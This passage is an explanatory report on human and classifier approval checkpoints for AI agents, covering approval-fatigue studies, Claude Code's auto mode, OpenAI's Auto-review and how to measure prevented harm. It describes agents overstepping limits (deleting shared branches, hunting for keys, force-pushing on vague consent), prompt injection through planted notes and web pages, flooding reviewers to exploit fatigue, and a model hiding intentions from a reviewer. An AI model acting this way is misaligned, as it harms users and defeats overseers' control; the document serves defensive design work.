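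Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed about the same. If one action in a thousand is wrong and each pause costs $2, asking a reviewer who catches 17% of mistakes is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $11,800. If the reviewer catches only 5%, the mistake would have to cost more than $40,000.

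Anthropic was defending a change to its product, so the trial's set-up deserves a close look. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people guarding their own files might read more carefully. The testers also answered many routine prompts that were right to approve, which is realistic because real users develop the same habit of approving. The decline over a session is less certain than the overall rate. Testers who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they may have been overrepresented among those who reached 50, and Anthropic doesn't report placing the dangerous command at random. It also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in the trial.

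People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

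These participants had nothing at stake either, so low stakes alone probably don't explain the 13.6%. They answered only 18 requests, more than a third of which should have been refused, and each request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. The two rates also measure different things, because approving an extra action isn't always a mistake. Of the 34 people, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have welcomed, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. The 13.6% is best read as the rate for people who face a long series of technical commands with little at stake.

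### Prompts and plans

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them, because most commands are harmless. If 3% of the commands were bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

Users' settings are better evidence that approval prompts tire people. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 62% had used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Of the 290 public reports of damaged or exposed files that Zhong and colleagues collected, 80 involved users who had switched approval off.

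Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans and have opinions about them. It doesn't mean that they catch 39% of dangerous plans, since they may reject a plan only because they want the work done differently. How a decision is displayed may matter as much as its size. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed research and commercial products and found that most approval prompts in commercial use show a raw command on one line. Plans and file edits have the most informative displays.

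Some direct evidence supports asking less often and about larger units of work. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. They checked the work either only at the end or also at a few intermediate points, chosen by a model that weighed the time spent checking against the time spent finding and redoing faulty steps. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the intermediate checks, and 81% of participants preferred them. The study concerns mistakes that people can repair, so it helps with spacing out ordinary reviews but doesn't settle when to stop an irreversible action.

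Fewer prompts don't guarantee better answers. Another of Yan's groups, with 35 people, first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. The group that answered every request approved 40%. These approval rates aren't directly comparable, because people in the rules group saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask", and Yan can't explain the difference. Only 10 of the 35 chose "never" for private information, though it would have blocked every overreaching request for that information without stopping any required action.

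A batch request, like the one for thirty refunds described earlier, is a sensible way to ask about several actions at once, because the reviewer still sees the exact details.

### What happens with experience

Approval fatigue can also develop over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub in 2025, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, it rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

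Another possible explanation is that the agents' code improved. Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality. They favour habituation, partly because comments per review fell by 22%, but better code would also attract fewer comments. Between January and June 2025, approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, while approvals of agents' code rose. This makes a general drop in standards unlikely, but it is consistent with both habituation and better agent code. Stronger evidence for habituation is that approval was more closely related to the number of reviews a person had done than to the date. The median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which probably reflects longer queues rather than slower reading.

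Even the most experienced reviewers approved code changes far less often than Claude Code users approve prompts. A code change is a larger unit to review than a prompt, and the reviewer sees exactly what will change.

Many programmers say they don't read agents' permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so practitioners may be less careful than they say.

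About 77% of the same respondents said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it works only if the request makes the danger visible. Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, because someone who clicks "allow" fifty times may be tired or in a hurry.

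### A model of a tiring reviewer

If attention runs out, sending more actions to a reviewer can make the system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, illustrates this with a simulation. A filter gives each of 125 actions a risk score. Actions that score at or above a threshold go to a reviewer, and the rest run. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

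r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, *s* is the reliability lost with each request beyond *C*, and r_min is the lowest reliability can fall. Turan sets *s* to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, but has a 60% chance of catching one at the 45th and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

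| Capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through when everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the filter sends too few actions, dangerous ones run without review, but if it sends all 125, harmless actions use up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrive. With a capacity of 25, average reliability is about 65% over 80 requests (64% of the actions) but only about 48% over 125. Beyond the best setting, the loss of attention outweighs the benefit of sending the reviewer a few more dangerous actions.

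This depends on how well the filter separates riskier actions from safer ones. If its scores were random, sending more actions to review would always catch more dangerous ones on average. Each extra review would have at least a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action, and the actions it delayed would be no more dangerous than the one it added. A company with a poor filter therefore can't make itself safer just by sending fewer requests.

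Turan says that this is a simulation. Nobody fitted the formula to real reviewers, who can recover after a break and make mistakes even when fresh. In Anthropic's trial, people caught only about 17% even early in a session. Turan labelled two-thirds of the actions in the simulation as dangerous, whereas dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work. The simulation supports the idea that the best setting can be less than full review, but the 42% and 57% figures don't predict what a company would see.

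The model also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue. Suppose the attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, and the filter sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer. The malicious action arrives as about the 45th request, when a reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 40% chance of approving it. If the filter sends only 26% of harmless actions, the malicious one arrives as about the 14th request, and the reviewer catches it.

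### What the request should show

It is often hard to tell from a command what it will do. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect on the user's files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a better approval request helps the person deciding. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A note planted by an attacker leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so nothing in the call itself looks wrong. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of request, each judged six harmless and six dangerous requests.

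| What the request showed | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

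In the last version, reviewers could read above the buttons that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor, but not whether this broke the rules. Most of the improvement came from providing the facts. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain, with a plausible range from 20 points fewer dangerous approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, stating the consequence made no difference, and people approved 7 of 30 dangerous requests with either display.

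The fullest request took 17 seconds longer to answer than the shortest, which costs about 28 cents at $60 an hour. The drop in approvals of harmless requests, from 91.7% to 85.8%, could matter more. If that drop is real and one request in a thousand is dangerous, reviewers would stop about 58 more harmless requests per thousand and catch 0.3 more dangerous ones. But half of the requests in the experiment were dangerous, which probably made people more suspicious than they would be at work.

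A summary can also give people false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tried it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent, and they too were often highly confident while missing hidden defects. A company should therefore measure what reviewers miss, for example by planting test commands ("Testing whether checkpoints prevent harm"), rather than judge its requests by how confident reviewers feel.

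### Two requests for the same payment

Suppose the kettle shop's agent is paying a supplier, and the account number comes from an email that may be fraudulent. A poor request looks like this:

> Allow the agent to run this command?
>
> `python3 pay_due.py --supplier 118 --confirm`
>
> Yes / Yes, and don't ask again / No

A good request for the same payment looks like this:

> Pay 4,850.00 euros to Brandt Kitchenware, account ending 2207?
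>
> Marta's instruction, 9:12 today: "Pay the supplier invoices due on Friday."
>
> The shop has never paid this account. Its last 14 payments to Brandt went to the account ending 9031. The new number comes from an email that arrived yesterday.
>
> The shop can't cancel this payment once the bank has sent it. It would get the money back only if the recipient returned it.
>
> Approve this payment / Refuse this payment / Refuse all payments to this account / Hold until Friday noon
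>
> If nobody answers by Friday noon, the payment will not go out.

The poor request doesn't show the amount, the recipient or the change of account, and its second option would remove the checkpoint from later payments. The good request shows the change of account, so the reviewer can hold the payment and phone Brandt on the number in the shop's own records to check that the change is real.

The harness should fill in these details from the call, the payment history and its record of where the agent found the account number. If the agent filled them in, it might be misled by the email and describe the new account as "updated supplier details". If the harness can't determine a detail, such as the source of the number, it should mark it as unknown in the request.

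The shop can give the same kind of information for other actions. A request to delete files should show how many files would be deleted, where they are, and whether a tested backup exists. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be rolled back and how, because practitioners already consider this when they decide.

They also recommend letting people refuse an approach as well as a single action. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. In the good request, "Refuse all payments to this account" addresses this problem, as long as the program that holds the payment key enforces the refusal for every tool.

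### Who answers, and how often

Even a good request fails if it goes to the wrong person. The payment to Brandt should go to someone who knows the supplier and has authority to spend 4,850 euros. A request to change a live database should go to an engineer who runs it. The harness can choose the reviewer based on the type of action and the amount, with a named substitute for when that person is away.

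The reviewer should also be someone other than the person who gave the agent the task. Marta wants the invoices off her desk, so she is tempted to approve. One of Salerno's interviewees, describing a deadline three hours away, said, "I'm not going to read anything." *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that whoever oversees an agent shouldn't benefit from the output they approve. Involving a second person takes time, and that person knows less about the task, which is why the good request includes Marta's instruction. A separate reviewer is worthwhile mainly for large or irreversible actions. An owner who works alone can't separate the roles, but can hold a large or irreversible payment until the next morning.

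Finally, the company should limit how many requests each reviewer gets per hour. At 33 seconds each, 20 requests take 11 minutes, while 100 take 55 minutes and leave little time for other work. No study has established the right limit, but the drop after 50 prompts in Anthropic's trial is a reason to start well below 50 per session. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. Yu and colleagues recommend rotation and a second look at long runs of approvals by one reviewer. Tracking how quickly reviewers answer can reveal that they have stopped reading, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it to judge performance.

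Requests over a reviewer's limit should wait or go to another reviewer. They should never run automatically, because an attacker could then get an action approved by flooding the queue. If the queue is full every day, the company should reduce the number of requests by making more actions reversible, combining related calls, or letting a program decide the routine ones.

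## Letting a program decide

The program that takes over routine approvals is usually an approval classifier. The best documented one is auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a preview for Team plan customers.

### Three tiers and two checks

Auto mode sorts an agent's actions into three tiers, and only the third reaches the classifier. The first tier covers tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files, along with commands the user's own rules allow. The second covers edits to files inside the project folder, which run without a check because the user can review them later through version control. The third covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and edits outside the project. When auto mode starts, the harness suspends any permission rule broad enough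 to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule that allows every Python command, because the classifier would otherwise never receive the riskiest commands.

Suppose an engineer at the kettle shop asks Claude to fix how a page displays prices and to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work in a Git project). Claude reads the page (a first-tier action) and edits it (a second-tier action). It then writes a shell command that would delete every old branch from the team's shared server, and the command goes to the classifier.

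In the first, quick check, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt, and most calls pass. If the answer is to block, the model rereads the same material and reasons through the case before deciding. It should block the deletion of the branches because the request was vague, the deletion is destructive, and the engineer may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Anthropic based its version of this example on an incident inside the company.

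### What the classifier blocks

The March version had more than twenty rules, in four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Deleting cloud storage in bulk, or sending internal data outside the company |
| Weakening security | Turning off logging, or changing the agent's own permissions |
| Trusting something without good reason | Running code from an unknown project, or searching for keys that might work |
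| Bypassing review or affecting other people | Deploying to the live site, or changing a job that the agent didn't start |

Together, the groups cover all four reasons for pausing set out earlier. The third group would have covered the PocketOS agent's search for a key. By late 2026, Anthropic's documentation listed more than 40 kinds of blocked action, many of them much more specific, such as disabling a test that guards a security feature.

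The rules are written in ordinary language, and a company can add its own. It can also list the servers and services it trusts, since by default the classifier treats only the project and its connected repositories as trusted. Anthropic divides the rules into hard and soft blocks. A hard block, such as the one on sending private data outside, applies whatever the user says, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The user can lift a soft block by asking for the exact action. For example, a user who wants to overwrite a branch's shared history can say "force-push this branch", but "clean up the repo" is not specific enough.

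### Why it doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own messages and the results its tools return.

Anthropic removes the agent's messages because they might persuade the classifier. An agent could mistakenly write "this target is definitely agent-owned" about a server it didn't set up, and a classifier that reads this may accept it. Anthropic also removes tool results because an attacker's text can enter through them. If a web page tells the agent to send the shop's passwords to some address, the classifier doesn't need the page's text to determine that the user never asked for this.

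When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier got worse at catching overreach. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic has since had the harness collect a few facts itself and pass them to the classifier. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness checks whether there is any.

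The classifier reads the user's messages, so an instruction such as "don't deploy until I've reviewed it" makes it block deployments it would otherwise allow. This is more reliable than an instruction that only the agent reads, but the harness doesn't store it as a rule. If compaction removes the message, the restriction is lost, much as Yue's instruction to the OpenClaw agent was. Anthropic recommends a permission rule for any restriction that must be guaranteed.

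### After a refusal

When the program blocks a call, it tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer route without trying to get around the block. Claude might then list the old branches and ask the engineer at the kettle shop which ones to delete. This makes false alarms much less disruptive, because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a wrongly blocked call, and the user is unaffected.

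After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the limit mentioned earlier, the harness sends the decision back to the user. In March it ended unattended runs that reached this limit, but according to the current documentation it now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. This avoids losing a night's work over a few false alarms, but it lets an agent keep trying indefinitely, so a company that runs agents overnight should set its own limit.

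If the classifier fails to return a usable answer, the harness blocks the action, so auto mode fails closed.

### How many dangerous actions it misses

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls stopped | Real overreach missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
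| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first check caught. These make up about 60% of the final misses on real overreach (10.4 of the 17 points). A company that builds its own classifier for a few high-stakes actions could therefore leave out the second check and have a person review whatever the first one flags.

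The false alarm rate is fairly precise for Anthropic's own staff, because 10,000 calls is a large sample. It may be higher at a company that hasn't yet listed the services it trusts. The miss rate is far less certain. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine misses, and the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the range of true rates that fit a sample, is

(*m* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

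Here *m* is the observed miss rate (9/52), *n* is the number of cases (52), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is (0.210 ± 0.109) ÷ 1.074, or about 9% to 30%. If a company's agents attempted 100 such actions a year, about 9 to 30 could get through.

The interval also depends on the 52 cases being typical, which they may not be. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

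Repeated attempts can raise the chance that a forbidden action gets through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, an agent would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time. Attempts at the same action are not independent, since the classifier will often give the same answer twice, but the calculation shows why it matters to limit how many times an agent can be refused.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but counted vague approval as consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), it treated this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of something similar. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it found did more harm than good. Its documentation now sets a stricter standard, under which "you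 can force-push" does not authorise a force-push unless the user also names the branch. Anthropic has not published a new miss rate on real overreach, so there is no way to tell how much this helped.

### Harm in real sessions

In August Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It used sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for instance, scored 7. Unrequested harm at that level or above occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was lower with auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

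Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of flagged sessions on live systems lead to serious harm and 1% of all others do, whichever mode the user picks. If 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto mode sessions involved live systems, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. This pattern is plausible, since Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes work by hand. The bias could also make manual approval look safer than it is, if cautious people prefer it.

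If some sessions were flagged because the classifier had blocked something, the auto mode group would contain extra sessions in which nothing harmful ran, making its rate look lower. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions either. The comparison is decent evidence that auto mode is no worse than manual approval as people practise it, but weak evidence that it more than halves the harm. The trial with 1,053 testers was better controlled because both reviewers judged the same commands, but it measured refusals, not harm.

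In red-teaming by the AI safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

### From preview to default

Based on these results, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same plans the following week. In current versions of Claude Code, auto mode is the default for interactive sessions on every plan, although sessions still start in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law.

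The October rollout covers more than the evidence does, because Anthropic's published figures all concern Claude Code. A programmer's mistakes often stay in a folder under version control. Someone who uses a Claude app to handle email or bookings has fewer ways to undo a mistake, and nobody has published miss rates for that kind of work.

### Tests by outside researchers

The first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), reported much worse results than Anthropic's own. It gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. Of the actions that went too far, 81% were allowed. More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the classifier because they were edits inside the project, and agents often used such edits when the normal command was missing. Of the 160 actions the classifier reviewed,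 it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the 17% figure, since they chose tasks designed to be ambiguous. They also tested the first version of the classifier, in April. The result fits Anthropic's account of the typical miss, because the user's consent is vague in almost all of these tasks. Users can therefore make both the classifier and the agent more reliable with precise requests.

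*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, used 682 tasks that each paired a reasonable programming request with a specific danger, such as a leaked password. With no approval step, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm and the agent safely completed 57.4%. Under auto mode, both figures were lower, at 14.8% and 44.0%. These results are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product, because the researchers ran the classifier on an OpenAI model and used a third company's model as the agent. The two conditions also used different harnesses, which could account for some of the difference.

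The study's more important finding is that the text of a command doesn't always show whether it is dangerous, which limits any classifier that relies on text. For example, `make clean && make` deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show. Of the 102 tasks where the danger was hidden like this, 62.7% ended in harm under auto mode, not much below the 71.6% with no approval at all.

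Wu and colleagues' remedy is to run the command first in an isolated copy of the project, with no network access, and show the classifier what changed. If the classifier blocks the command, the harness discards the copy. Replacing auto mode's own check with this one, using the same models, reduced harm in the hidden-danger tasks from 62.7% to 6.9% without increasing false alarms. In a separate comparison, a classifier given the full conversation but not the commands' effects blocked 61.8% of harmless commands that looked identical to dangerous ones. When it was shown the effects, it blocked 1.0%.

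This trial run would have shown 55,550 files where the developer expected 7,300. It works only for effects that stay inside the copy, so the harness can't test a payment or an email this way. A script that behaves differently on its second run could also still do damage.

### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI released a similar mode for Codex in April 2026, in which a separate agent reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox (OpenAI, *Auto-review*). Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer is separate because the main agent is trained to finish the task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval as another obstacle.

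In the snapshot of 10,000 actions described earlier, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests that left the sandbox. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer route four times and asked the user three times, so people had to answer three requests instead of 720.

| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading and editing inside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox, and tools set to need approval |
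| Agent's messages and tool results | Left out | Included, but not the agent's hidden reasoning |
| When it stops the agent | 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of invented cases |
| False alarms | 0.4% of real calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

The error rates don't show which product is better, since one company tested real cases and the other invented ones. The companies do disagree about what the reviewer should read. OpenAI's reviewer can check where a job number came from, which Anthropic's cannot, but it also reads text that an attacker or the agent may have written to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in their own tests where someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command. They also warn that the reviewer doesn't protect against a model that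 hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

There is little independent evidence on Auto-review. Wu and colleagues left it out because most of the harms in their tasks happen inside the sandbox, where it reviews nothing. The testing company Trajectory Labs compared it with auto mode in a study that Anthropic commissioned. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with attackers' instructions planted in what the agents read. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models under auto mode, but the average success rate was only 0.09% with auto mode off, so the test shows almost nothing about Anthropic's classifier. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the current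 figure may be different.

### Blind spots and consent

A program has the great advantage of not getting tired, as the trial with 1,053 testers showed. For this reason, the software developer Simon Willison, who has long warned about attacks on agents, accepts that a classifier is better than having people constantly click to approve actions. He still wants more independent confirmation, and he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could do harm with.

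The main worry about the classifier is that it may share the agent's blind spots. By default, auto mode uses one Claude model to check another. If the agent assumes a database is only a test copy, a similar model that reads the same commands may make the same assumption.

There is little direct evidence on this, but *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) ran a related test. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and each then reviewed and revised both sets.

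| Writer | No review | Reviewed by itself | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Claude's work was no better overall after Claude reviewed it, as one would expect from shared blind spots. But GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably and made Claude's worse, so a different model is not necessarily a better reviewer. A company that wants a second opinion should choose a model that is both good at the job and different from the agent. The study tested only whether code was correct, and nobody has run the same comparison on approvals. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that missing information may matter more than which model does the review.

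A classifier also can't consent on anyone's behalf. The shop's manager authorises a payment by approving it, but a classifier that allows the same payment only predicts that something the manager said earlier covered it. If the manager never mentioned the payment, nobody has authorised it, however sensible it is. When an action affects other people, such as swapping two employees' shifts, the user's messages don't contain those people's consent.

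Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the same issue of what it means for a user to authorise an action, in runs that last hours or days. Classifiers need the user's informed consent, but getting it shouldn't interrupt the work. These aims conflict because the more exactly a user must name an action, the more often the agent has to come back and ask. Anthropic partly resolves this conflict by sending some requests to a person instead of the classifier, even in auto mode. This happens when an outside tool is marked as needing the user's own answer or when an organisation requires approval for it.

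### Where to keep a person

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The earlier cost rule supports this. Suppose an action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a mistake that costs $50,000. If the classifier misses 17% of such mistakes, the expected loss is still $8.50 per action. A $2 review is worth adding if the person catches at least a quarter of the mistakes the classifier misses, which takes a well-designed request and an attentive reviewer. If the mistake would cost $5,000 instead, the remaining expected loss is $0.85, so a $2 review would cost more than it could save.

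Some of Anthropic's customers already divide the work this way. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each call by hand, because "you're still responsible for what happens." At the healthcare company Garner Health, a manager uses auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve emails or other messages to people.

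The kettle shop could let the classifier handle work on its test site and require a person's approval for live deployments and payments to new accounts. Claude Code applies rules that require asking the user before it consults the classifier, and a matching rule always produces a prompt. But the rule has to match the command as the agent writes it. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with `git push` misses the same push written as `git -C shop push`, and recommends a check that inspects the full text of the command.

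## Testing whether checkpoints prevent harm

A checkpoint can pause exactly the calls it should and still prevent little harm. The reviewer may approve the dangerous ones, the agent may do the same damage another way, or people may get so many harmless approval requests that they switch the checkpoint off. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring what reviewers detect, how well they intervene, how much time and mental effort they spend, and whether recovery works. Six measures cover most of what it recommends.

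| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Dangerous actions allowed ÷ all dangerous actions reviewed | Damage through actions that never reach the checkpoint |
| False alarm rate | Harmless actions stopped ÷ all harmless actions reviewed | The cost of each wrong stop |
| Pauses per run | Requests to a person ÷ runs | Whether the person reads them |
| Quality of decisions | Share of requests with a known right answer that the reviewer gets right | Requests unlike those in the test |
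| Tasks completed | Share of runs that finish the job | Damage done along the way |
| Harm | Share of runs with damage, and its size, with and without the checkpoint | Disasters too rare to occur in the test |

The first two measures depend on someone's judgment of which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87, so the same checkpoint would have had a different miss rate depending on whose labels were used. Two people should therefore label the actions separately before a test, and settle their disagreements before they know the results.

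How much checking reviewers do and how confident they feel are equally poor guides to whether they find defects. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but often never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

The number of pauses also doesn't measure how well people decide. For the 44 people in a third group in Yan's study, a model approved eight required actions, leaving each person ten requests to answer, including all seven that overreached. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching requests, no more than the group that answered every request.

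### Blocked actions and prevented harm

To find out how much harm a checkpoint prevents, evaluators have to compare runs with and without it. Counting the calls it refused isn't enough, because some of them might have been harmless, and in other cases the agent may have already done the damage or done it later by another route.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, made this comparison with an agent doing programming tasks in a sandbox. A small model scored each proposed command for risk. If the score was above a threshold, the gate refused the command and let the agent try something else, up to twice. A run counted as harmful if the agent broke a written rule, for example by using the network or changing files outside its own folders. The researchers ran the same 7,200 combinations of task and random seed without a gate, with a lenient gate and with a strict one.

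| | No gate | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 34.5% | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Harmful runs if every refusal had ended the run | – | 24.5% | 10.0% |

The lenient gate would have refused a command in 1,032 of the ungated runs, but it reduced the number of harmful runs by only about 410. For the strict gate, the figures are 2,929 and about 1,290. The second row of the table shows how much harm the agent did after a refusal. The lenient gate's actual reduction was 5.7 percentage points, but assuming that a refusal ended the danger would have given an estimate of 10.

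Treating every refusal as final could have reversed the researchers' decision. They had agreed in advance to approve a gate only if they could be confident that at most 25% of runs were harmful and that the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks. The strict gate passed and the lenient one failed. If the researchers had relied on the figures that assume refusals are final, they would have approved the lenient gate and rejected the strict one, because task completion under the strict gate was only 33.4% by that measure.

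The benefit was smaller in a simulated airline's customer service, where harm meant changing a booking against the airline's policy. Without a gate, 51.2% of runs were harmful. A gate that ended the run at the first risky call cut this to 46.2%, but one that let the agent retry cut it only to 49.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. In both settings, the reviewer was a program and the agents were far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A broken rule also did not necessarily cause a loss.

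Zhao's group also found that telling an agent about the gate can change how many runs the gate stops. In a test with a weaker agent, the gate stopped 153 of 400 runs when the agent didn't know about it and 181 when the agent was told about it in the prompt. Ten runs were harmful in each case. A company should therefore test an agent with the prompt it will use at work, and should not assume that the agent is safer because more runs are stopped.

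Logs need to record when harm happened as well as whether it did. A gate that would stop an agent at step 3 can't prevent it from deleting a file at step 2. In one set of 300 runs, logs with timing showed with 95% confidence that at most 6.4% of runs would be harmful with a gate in place. Without the timing, the same runs could only show that at most 15.9% would be.

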